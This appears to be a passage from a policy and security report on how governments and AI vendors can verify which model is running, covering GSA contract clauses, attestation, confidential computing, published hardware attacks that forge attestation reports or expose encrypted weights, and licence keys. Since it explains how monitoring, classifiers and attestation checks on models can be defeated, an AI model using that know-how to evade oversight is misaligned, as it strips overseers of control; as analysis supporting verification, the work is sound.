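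The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's civilian purchasing agency, considered a blunter rule. Under a March 2026 draft clause in GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read the ban as aimed at filters and other guardrails around the model. The ban would have removed these guardrails, which a vendor can adjust most easily, and left in place the trained-in limits that worried the D.C. Circuit. A revised draft in June dropped the ban, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

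Another provision in the earlier proposal dealt more directly with updates. It would have required contractors to tell the government about certain changes to the AI systems they used, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. The customer could not veto a change but would know when to test again, and giving notice would take the vendor little effort. This seems the most useful measure in these drafts for verification.

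### Google's opposite choice

Google appears to have given the customer control of the filters. Its April 2026 deal for classified work requires it to adjust safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it makes those decisions itself, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes the reported wording, under which the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause includes target selection under autonomous weapons, so it covers the data-centre case that OpenAI's argument leaves open. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

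Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Its "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight.

Google's terms largely remove the customer's fear of unwanted refusals. Google might still infer what the department wants to do from a request to loosen a particular filter, but it would have agreed in advance to comply. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google or xAI documents it received, though this proves little because the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks.

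Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. OpenAI's right to let its model refuse looks like a small veto, and the company seems to know that this annoys the government. Altman hoped that OpenAI's technical lead would keep the government interested even if its "safety stack annoys them", according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. That lead gives the safeguards commercial protection, which would weaken if a more compliant rival caught up.

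### Foreign suppliers and sovereign clouds

Governments outside the United States also have to worry that the vendor's home state could order it to stop serving them. One such order, in June 2026, made Anthropic limit foreign access to two models. A service that the vendor runs is the most exposed to these orders because the vendor can close the customer's account. A model already delivered to the customer's own machines would keep working, at least until it needed replacing.

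Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to ease this worry. To judge one, a ministry needs to know who holds the encryption keys, who installs updates and who reads the logs. Even if a foreign company runs the data centre inside the ministry's country, employs local staff and lets the ministry hold its own keys, the company can still install a stricter classifier or stop the service. An order from the company's home government could also put the local staff in a difficult position. If the ministry installs the updates itself, the company can no longer change the service without the ministry's knowledge, but the ministry still depends on the company for the next version. A log of what the company's engineers do is useful only if they cannot edit it.

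Holding the keys protects stored files from the supplier but does not by itself hide prompts from whoever runs the machine. The model must process readable text, so an operator with enough access to a running server may be able to read it too. A government that wants to exclude the supplier completely will therefore prefer to run the model itself on a disconnected system. The model's vendor then sees none of the requests and, as with Claude Gov, can rely only on the contract.

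## Remote attestation: evidence of what software is running

A ministry running a model on an isolated network, or a vendor running one in a government cloud, can tell the other which version it has loaded. Either could be mistaken or lying, and the other side cannot inspect the machine. With remote attestation, the machine's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and anyone who trusts the hardware's maker can check the signature. Of the four questions, this helps most with identity, which is whether the running model is the one the customer accepted.

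### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Most such systems use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Running programs inside TEEs is called confidential computing. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Newer TEEs can hold a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, so ordinary programs run in them with few changes.

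Attestation then takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip, where software cannot extract it. It also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the low-level firmware and ending with the program that will load the model. These hashes are called measurements.
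3. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the evidence, sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the measurements, comparing the measurements with a list of approved values.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the three checks in the last step. The verifier checks the signature to detect forged reports, and the random number to detect whether an operator is replaying a genuine report from before it changed the software. The verifier also compares the hash with approved values, because a hash alone doesn't identify the software.

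Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own firmware, so the evidence has to cover them too. Red Hat (2026) explains that an NVIDIA GPU with these features verifies its own firmware before the operating system can communicate with it. NVIDIA offers a service that compares the GPU's report and the main processor's measurements with known good values.

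The two sides also have to agree on the approved values. If the vendor writes the loading program and just gives the ministry its hash, the ministry is trusting the vendor again. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI vendor Anthropic, recommends letting every party read the source code and making the build reproducible. One party builds the program from the source code and publishes it. The others build it on their own computers and check that they get an identical file. The ministry then knows that the approved hash belongs to the code it has read.

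### Tying the report to the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise making the loading program generic, so that it works with many models and rarely needs to change. Its measurement is therefore the same whether it loads version 1 of a model, version 2 or a sabotaged copy of either, so the signed report needs a separate hash of the weights.

In one method, the loading program hashes the weights it has received and puts the result in a field of the report that software can fill in, which the chip signs along with the measurements. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes another method, for fine-tuning, in which a security chip found on most server motherboards records the finished weights in its registers.

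In the first method, the chip signs whatever hash the loading program supplies, even a false one. The verifier must therefore use the measurements to confirm that the right program is running before trusting its hash of the weights. The same approach works for the standing instructions and the safety classifier. Bicakci's design, for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model, covers the scoring rules and the prompt template as well as the model.

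### Versions 1 and 2, from each side

Suppose the ministry has tested version 1 and entered its hash in the register of approved versions, along with the measurement of the loading program. When the machine restarts, the ministry's verifier sends a random number and receives a report. If everything matches, the ministry knows that the weights in memory are the ones it tested, which a check of the files on disk could not establish. If the integrator has loaded version 2 early, or loaded the wrong file, the hash will not match and the ministry can refuse to send requests to that machine. Version 2 will fail this check until the ministry has finished acceptance testing and added the new hash to the register.

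The ministry gains more from attestation when the vendor runs the model. A user today cannot check which model produced an answer, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). With attestation, the ministry's software can require a report of what the server is running before it sends anything. Google Cloud publishes tools that do this. The user's program opens an encrypted session with a server that has proved what it is running, and only that server can decrypt the prompts.

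Attestation could also reveal the unannounced classifier updates that OpenAI's arrangement seems to permit. If the classifier is part of the measured software, any change to it changes the report. The ministry would then know when to rerun its test questions, though not what had changed. But if the vendor runs the classifier on a separate server that isn't measured, updating it won't change the report.

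The vendor worries instead that the ministry may have fine-tuned version 1 to remove its refusals, or switched off a monitor that the contract requires. A report containing version 1's hash and the monitor's measurement rules out both for the machine that produced it. It doesn't cover any other machine, so the completeness question remains unanswered.

A vendor can narrow this gap by delivering the weights encrypted. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the machine creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed report. The vendor's key server checks the report and sends back the decryption key, encrypted so that only that machine can decrypt it. A copy of the encrypted weights is then useless on a machine without approved software, provided the TEE keeps the decrypted weights from the machine's owner. This is harder to guarantee when the owner is the customer.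 Anthropic also mentions a possible later addition, a loading program that would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, so the customer could not simply disconnect the classifier.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at startup. This timing matters to both sides because a report from Monday still describes the model running on Thursday only if the loading program cannot swap the weights without a restart. Somebody has to read the program's source code to confirm that it cannot.

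### On an isolated network

Commercial verifiers are generally online services, such as the ones run by NVIDIA and Intel. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how the Canadian AI company sends its evidence to Intel's service, Intel Trust Authority. A machine on an isolated network can't reach these services, so the ministry has to run its own verifier and carry in the approved values and the manufacturer's certificates on disk.

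That is enough to answer the ministry's own question. But if the ministry only tells the vendor that its verifier reported a match, the vendor has to take the ministry's word for it. The vendor needs the signed report itself. Anyone can deliver the report, including the ministry, because altering it would break the signature. For the same reason, the ministry cannot black out a line it considers secret, as it could in a log.

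A ministry might well agree to release such reports, because they contain hashes and version numbers but no prompts. Its security officers could still object, because firmware versions show which known flaws the ministry has yet to fix, and reports covering every machine show how much computing power it has.

The vendor's random number also has to come in by hand. If that takes two days, the ministry has two days' notice and could load version 1 just for the check. The vendor would learn only that one machine had the right model in memory at some point after the vendor chose the number.

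An isolated verifier's list of revoked keys can also be out of date. Chip makers withdraw trust from leaked keys and from firmware with known flaws. An online verifier can fetch the latest list at any time, but an isolated one has only the list on the last disk delivered. With quarterly deliveries, the ministry's verifier could keep accepting a leaked key for up to three months. A vendor that checks exported reports on its own premises can use the current list.

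Encrypted delivery causes the most friction. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline for especially risky models until someone needs to decrypt the weights. On an isolated network, the vendor would have to place its key server inside the ministry's building or send someone with the key. If every restart needs the vendor's approval, a power cut during an operation could leave the ministry without a model until the vendor responds.

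### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, is the fullest public demonstration of attested model identity. The method is meant to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the company that made it. This would suit a ministry that wants to keep its acceptance tests secret from a vendor that won't share its weights.

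The design has three steps, each run inside a TEE. The first step is optional and compresses a model that is too large to test. The model's owner checks the TEE's signed report, then sends it the encrypted model. The TEE compresses the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the compressed version came from the original.

In the audit, the owner sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test code and test questions. The TEE runs the tests and releases a single overall result. It also publishes a signed statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

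The last step, everyday use, begins when the owner loads the model into a new TEE, which hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the published statements. A user then sends an encrypted prompt, and the answer comes back with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer. A model that passed the audit therefore cannot be replaced unnoticed by an unaudited one, whether through fraud or because somebody deployed the wrong version.

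Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran it on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which runs on ordinary processors, not GPUs. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising news articles and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without a TEE, and the uncompressed model on a GPU. Speed and price are measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

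| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes. Most of the delay comes from running without a GPU, since the TEE slowed the processor by only about 10%. The TEE roughly doubled the price, however, because it needed a larger machine. The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by the paper's own prices, that figure applies to the processor without a TEE. With the TEE, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU.

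Schnabl and colleagues did not build a version on GPUs with confidential computing, but expected it to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. They noted that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs at once, which the largest models need. *OpenPcc* (2026) has since described an open-source prototype that runs language models with attestation on Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The Cambridge figures are best read as the costs of one early prototype.

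The design has two weaknesses as a substitute for a ministry's own acceptance testing. First, if the audit used a compressed copy, the full model might behave differently on the rare inputs that matter. Second, the audit releases only an overall result, so the ministry has to write test code in advance that recognises every kind of bad answer. Testers looking for hidden behaviour usually want to read the odd answers and follow them up.

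### Which vendors offer it

Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that of Amazon in less detail, as it stood on May 22. It found that Google sold attested virtual machines but did not offer attestation through the service that runs its Gemini models. Amazon likewise had TEEs but did not offer them through its model service. Anthropic and OpenAI, it reported, "do not document confidential inference". Ansari concluded that vendors' product decisions were holding attested inference back, since the technology already existed.

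In April, Bicakci credited Anthropic with a published technical approach to confidential inference. Anthropic's own pages show that both accounts are partly right. Anthropic did publish a white paper with Pattern Labs in June 2025. But *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the post that introduced the paper, calls the work early and says it is "too soon to forecast" what features might follow. Anthropic had published a design and was working on a system for its own use, but it was not offering customers a product.

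The post also shows that the design still required considerable trust. Because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. It was also exploring arrangements more useful to a ministry, in which outside parties would check the trusted code and run their own key servers.

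For OpenAI, the survey's finding is out of date. On November 25, Altman announced that the company was testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The company had been preparing for this and has advertised for engineers to join a Private Computing team that builds on TEEs. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a related service that screens requests automatically and shows the company only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more. A ministry might accept that more readily than having vendor staff read its prompts, but OpenAI would have little information for deciding whether a flagged request broke the contract.

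The survey also left out two relevant companies, Microsoft and Cohere. It excluded Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that its service largely repackages OpenAI's, but Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere began offering attested inference to business customers in September and plans to release the software as open source so that outside auditors can examine it.

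A signed certificate for each answer, like the one in the Cambridge prototype, is further from being available. Ansari found no vendor that offered one and judged that it still needed years of research. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its servers can recognise the reasoning when a customer sends it back, but the signature does not certify the whole process from prompt to answer.

### The same model, whether sound or not

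A matching report shows only that the model is unchanged. If version 2 arrived with a backdoor, the report would still match. Aguirre and Millet, whose system records which data and code went into a fine-tuned model, acknowledge that their project had not addressed how to detect poisoned models or data. Bicakci similarly notes that attestation can show that the declared model processed an unaltered application, but not that its decision was sound.

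Attestation also doesn't show what the software is used for. If one analyst searches bulk data about citizens and another translates a foreign newspaper on the same machine with the same software, the attestation reports will be identical apart from their random numbers. The vendor would need logs to learn what people asked the model, and attestation could at most help show that the agreed logging program was running.

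### Trust in the chip maker

Trusting a signed report requires trusting the maker of the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the hardware provider must guarantee that the signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. Anyone who obtained the key could sign a report for software the machine never loaded. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties a customer need not trust, but notes that some of the hardware vendor's low-level firmware is closed source, so customers cannot inspect it.

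Relying on Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon for attestation is awkward for a sovereign customer outside the United States, because all four are American, as are most leading AI vendors. A customer that fears the US government could pressure its AI vendor has much the same reason to worry about its chip maker. An American vendor that sells to the Pentagon could worry that the government might pressure a chip maker to help it pass the vendor's inspection. No public evidence suggests that either has happened.

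Using several suppliers somewhat reduces the need to trust any one of them. *OpenPcc* combines evidence from the processor and the GPU so that users do not have to rely on one company controlling the whole system. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each side can choose which result to believe. They add that this makes secrets less safe, because every system then holds the weights and the test questions, and a single compromised system can leak them.

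A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer could remove the need to trust the chip maker. MIRI warns that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators reported progress with a proof system called FlashProve, and suggested that such proofs could one day help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For now, attestation is the method companies are putting into products.

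### Dependence on signatures

Attestation also depends on digital signatures that nobody can forge. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

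It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect any signature scheme used in attestation. If they do, an attacker might be able to forge a chip maker's signature and produce a report that passes verification for any software. Old reports would then lose value too, because a vendor that kept a report from 2026 as proof of what a ministry was running could no longer show that it wasn't forged later, unless a trusted third party had recorded it at the time.

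Replacing the cryptography may be slow where the signing key is part of the chip. Other parts are easier to change. Schnabl and colleagues used conventional algorithms in their prototype but note that a working system could use post-quantum ones. Newer schemes can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no systems in use were affected.

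## Confidential computing when the customer owns the hardware

A vendor that hands over ordinary weights loses control of them, while a customer that relies on the vendor's servers can lose its service at any time. With confidential computing, the ministry could own the machine and run the model on it without being able to read or copy the weights. This works only if the machine's owner cannot break into its TEE. Chip makers do not promise that protection for their current server products, and since 2025 researchers have shown how cheaply an owner can break in.

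### Running weights the owner cannot read

Suppose the vendor supplies version 2 for a server in the ministry's own building. Delivery would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor sends the encrypted weights on a disk.
2. The ministry's server starts the approved loading program in a TEE on its main processor. The hardware signs a report that covers the processor, the GPUs and the program.
3. The vendor's key server checks the report and releases the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can read.
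4. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
5. The processor and the GPU agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them, starting with the weights.
6. The GPU keeps the weights in protected memory and answers the ministry's prompts.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain how the link in step 5 works in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The encryption changes with every message, so identical data looks different each time it is sent. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it. The GPU closes the usual routes for remote management and debugging, except for basic health readings. When the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, the temporary keys disappear.

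If all this holds, the ministry cannot fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or run it without whatever monitor or classifier the loading program requires. The vendor also gets a partial answer to the completeness question, because it knows how many machines have received a key that lets them run the weights.

The ministry may gain a model that the vendor would otherwise refuse to let out of its own data centres, and the ministry's prompts stay in the building. In return, the ministry can't examine the weights directly, so its testers can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour. The ministry can adapt the model to its work only through software the vendor has approved.

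The same technology can protect the ministry's prompts when somebody else runs the machine. If a cloud provider runs the vendor's model for the ministry, the TEE is supposed to hide both the weights and the prompts from the provider. Cloud companies built their confidential computing products for roughly this case, in which the operator owns the hardware but has little reason to attack it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) separates three protections that a trusted computer may offer: secrecy, correct operation and availability. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to provide the first two, but they do not guarantee availability. NVIDIA excludes denial of service from the attacks its GPUs defend against, since an operator can always unplug the machine.

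### Speed and size

The Cambridge prototype was slow mostly because it had no GPU. Current GPUs lose little speed to the protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in mid-2026, compares the performance of an open model with 397 billion weights on the company's Blackwell Ultra GPUs with and without protection. The tests covered fourteen settings, with different prompt lengths and from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Protection cut output by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by about 4% on average. At that average, a ministry that would otherwise need 100 servers would need about 104.

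These figures come from NVIDIA, the manufacturer, and only two of the fourteen settings reached the 98% of normal speed in its headline. NVIDIA also used patched versions of the software that serves the model, so a customer with an older version might lose more speed. The slowdown varies with the workload. Each job sent to the GPU takes slightly longer to start, which matters most when the jobs are small, and data moves more slowly between the processor and the GPU.

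Older papers, including the Cambridge one and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe confidential computing as limited to one GPU. NVIDIA removed that limit in April 2025, when it released support for eight Hopper GPUs working together in one protected machine. But Hopper does not encrypt the traffic between those GPUs. A reply on the company's developer forum, under *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose that traffic, though the equipment to read those links may be hard to obtain.

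The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs, though software support came later than the hardware. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get the encrypted links to appear, learned that support would come in a later release, and eventually reported working eight-GPU systems. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, covers a whole rack and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation, and NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. Size and speed are therefore no longer good reasons to reject the approach, at least for a model that fits in one rack.

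Outsiders have trouble confirming that the protection works as described. A user can switch on NVIDIA's version with a single command, but security researchers have to work out what that command does. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the system and complained of proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated interaction between processor and GPU.

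### An owner who can open the case

A TEE is designed to resist hostile software, even when the attacker is the machine's own administrator. Server TEEs offer much less protection against someone who can attach equipment to the circuit board, and chip makers rely on the building's physical security to prevent such attacks. When a ministry houses the server, it controls that security, so even excellent guards don't protect the vendor from the ministry itself.

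Several groups published attacks of this kind in 2025 and 2026. SGX and TDX in the table are Intel's TEE technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. NVIDIA's GPUs depend on TDX or SEV-SNP because they need a protected main processor.

| Finding | Products affected | Consequence | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Theft of protected data, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
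| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Theft and alteration of protected data | Intel: out of scope, extra protection on some newer chips. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC | Theft of Intel attestation keys and forged reports; theft of secret keys from protected AMD machines | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
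| Security processor flaw, 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Possible running of unapproved code on the chip's security processor | Out of scope, but AMD issued fixes |

The chipmakers had drawn this boundary before the attacks appeared. Intel (2025) pointed to a 2021 publication that excluded such attacks, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in its replies to the Battering RAM team (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) and to TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The companies are consistent, but a vendor that reads only the marketing could easily miss the exclusion.

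NVIDIA's position is less clear. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" among the company's goals, with the example that devices placed on the memory connection should not leak data. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope and leave protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD. Two months later, TEE.fail showed that such a device could defeat the protection and that building one took little sophistication.

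Experts had long assumed that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment and puts the cost of its own setup at under $1,000. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. A defence ministry could have afforded even the $170,000. The low price matters more for the integrator's staff, because one technician with access to the server room might manage the attack without anybody's approval.

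### What a stolen attestation key does to the vendor

TEE.fail is the most serious of these findings for encrypted weights, because it breaks the check in step 3. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from Intel machines whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign reports for software running outside a TEE. They could also present a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own and pass NVIDIA's checks while running the work unprotected. A vendor's key server would accept the report as valid and from a genuine chip, and release the decryption key.

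A single successful attack would be enough for the vendor to lose control of the weights. It could refuse to release keys for version 3, but the ministry would already have version 2 as an unencrypted file that it could copy, fine-tune or run without a monitor. The vendor probably wouldn't know, because the reports it received would look normal and its staff might never be allowed into the server room.

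The published demonstrations so far have not targeted a large vendor's weights. Chuang and colleagues attacked blockchain services and tools for running programs in TEEs, including a front end for a language model. Encryption is still useful despite these flaws, because a disloyal employee can't simply walk out with a usable copy of a file. Somebody has to tamper with a server on purpose, and nobody could later describe that as an accident or a misreading of the contract. A vendor might reasonably accept this protection for a model whose theft it could survive, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a model it considers too dangerous to circulate freely.

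A software update cannot repair the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt their memory, which is built into the chip. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers protected memory more strongly but could cover only about 512 MB, and server chips gave up some of that strength to cover up to 1 TB. Researchers would have to find a way to combine the stronger protection with the larger capacity. Intel has told Chuang's group that current processors cannot receive a fix, and the group expects TEE.fail to remain usable for the foreseeable future. Intel does offer an optional protection against Battering RAM on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, the same families that TEE.fail affects.

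The flaw in AMD's security processor disclosed in 2026 had a better outcome. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the company released its first fixes in November 2025 and published the problem in August 2026. On an isolated network, the ministry would have to carry the update in by disk and install it. A vendor could refuse to release keys to machines without the update, as long as it could trust the machines' reports.

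Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 finding called Fabricked, in which whoever controls an AMD server could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A vendor would do well to leave Milan off its list of approved hardware. Such attacks matter especially to a ministry that uses someone else's data centre, because the operator could carry them out remotely.

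### Guarded sites protect one side

The usual advice is to keep the machines somewhere physically secure. *TEE Anchor* notes that physical attacks are harder in closely guarded places such as cloud data centres. After TEE.fail, some operators of blockchain services began checking that a processor sits in a known cloud facility. Chuang and colleagues describe this check and a stricter one, which accepts only individually listed processors in locations known to be secure. Intel likewise advises anyone who relies on an attestation report to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and suggests that an owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates.

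This advice works well for a ministry worried about its prompts. If a cloud provider runs the model, the ministry can insist on approved processors in a locked room with its own guards. The provider's staff then can't easily reach the hardware, and software attacks become the main concern. The vendor doesn't have this option when the server is in a ministry. It can use a list of approved processors to confirm that the chips are at the ministry, but the ministry is the party it worries about.

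Confidential computing therefore fits an arrangement in which neither the vendor nor the ministry has sole control of the hardware. Few defence ministries would want this arrangement for their most secret work, and sending a prompt to an outside building may be illegal no matter how well the building is guarded.

### A key the vendor must renew

Encrypting the weights also gives the ministry reason to fear an off switch again. If the machine needs the vendor's key to start, the vendor can stop the model by not supplying the key. Michael's charge that Anthropic could disable Claude would be fair if the weights were encrypted under a key that the vendor has to renew, though it was untrue of ordinary files.

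Renewable keys would give foreign customers even more to worry about, because an export order like the one of June 2026 could take effect inside a foreign ministry's most isolated building as soon as the current key expired.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses the closely related idea of hardware that needs a licence to run at full capacity. Online licences need a reliable connection to the issuer, while offline licences last for a set period and can be delivered by hand to an isolated site. The issuer can stop a customer from collecting licences in advance by requiring the hardware to answer a fresh challenge with its own secret key at each renewal. Harack and colleagues suggest treating a late request as a possible sign of tampering and a reason to inspect. They also warn that AI chips often fail or need maintenance, so a chip that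 stops responding is weak evidence of tampering.

The length of the licence determines how long the ministry can keep using the model without the vendor's consent. With a 90-day licence, the ministry has at most 90 days to find a replacement if the vendor refuses to renew. But if the vendor discovers a serious breach the day after a renewal, it has to tolerate it for another 89 days. A one-year licence would make the ministry much safer and the vendor's threat not to renew much weaker. A one-day licence would suit the vendor, but no defence ministry should accept it, because a courier would have to deliver a new licence every day, even during a war.

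The two sides could also agree that the key for an accepted version never expires. The ministry could then restart version 2 whenever it liked, and the vendor could withhold only version 3. That would leave the ministry about as secure as the Defense Department was with Claude. The machine would still have to store the key between restarts, and storage in the ministry's building would be exposed to the same physical attacks as the TEE.

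Harack and colleagues point out that the party checking compliance does not have to control the licences. The customer could issue them itself, in a way the vendor can observe. This removes the off switch, but the vendor can then only detect a forbidden use afterwards, not prevent it. A third party could hold the key instead, if both sides trust it to follow agreed conditions.

### Seals and joint inspection

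If the owner can always open the case, the next best protection may be to make opening it detectable. Harack and colleagues distinguish tamper resistance, which makes hardware harder and slower to modify, from tamper evidence, which lets an inspector discover modifications. They consider both very difficult against a state that will spend serious time and money. A sealed enclosure can rely on tiny physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce, so a replaced or reopened case no longer matches its record. Cameras and sensors for sound or electromagnetic signals can monitor the equipment from outside, though their recordings may reveal secrets or contain weaknesses.

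Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that evidence of tampering is the right standard, and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material. The comparison is weaker for theft of model weights. Nuclear inspectors can accept discovering a diversion afterwards partly because turning the material into a weapon takes time, but copying weights may take only hours. If inspectors visit every six months and find a broken seal in June, the weights could have been stolen in January, and a penalty would not recover them.

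Evidence of tampering found after the fact is more useful for checking compliance with the usage policy. A ministry that wants a later version of the model has a reason to keep its seals intact, and a broken seal would give the vendor grounds to ask questions even if it never learned how the model had been used. But inspecting the seals requires either letting the vendor's inspectors into a classified building or sending out hardware that may contain the ministry's secrets.

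The hardware must also be free of tampering when it arrives. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides check the supply chain and that inspectors attend the installation. After that, each device could answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave its owner very little time to modify it unnoticed. On an isolated network, a device inside the building would have to send the challenges, so both sides would need to trust that device too. The method fails if the owner has already copied the secret key used to answer the challenges.

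Some designs reduce how much equipment both sides have to understand. A modern GPU is too complicated, and contains too many trade secrets, for a ministry and a vendor to inspect together. Harack and colleagues favour building separate hardware that only does verification and installing it in the data centre. They think this hardware, together with a jointly checked facility for confidential tests, could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They are far less hopeful about models on weapons and other mobile devices, where states are very unlikely to accept detailed checks.

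They are more cautious about current confidential computing. They think it "certainly possible" that a capable state could find flaws that let it steal hidden data or corrupt the checks. TEE.fail has since given that warning considerable support.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would put an AI chip and all its memory into a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the chip and everything outside, read all data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Its design would be open for anyone to study, so a ministry would not have to rely on a chip maker's description of how it works.

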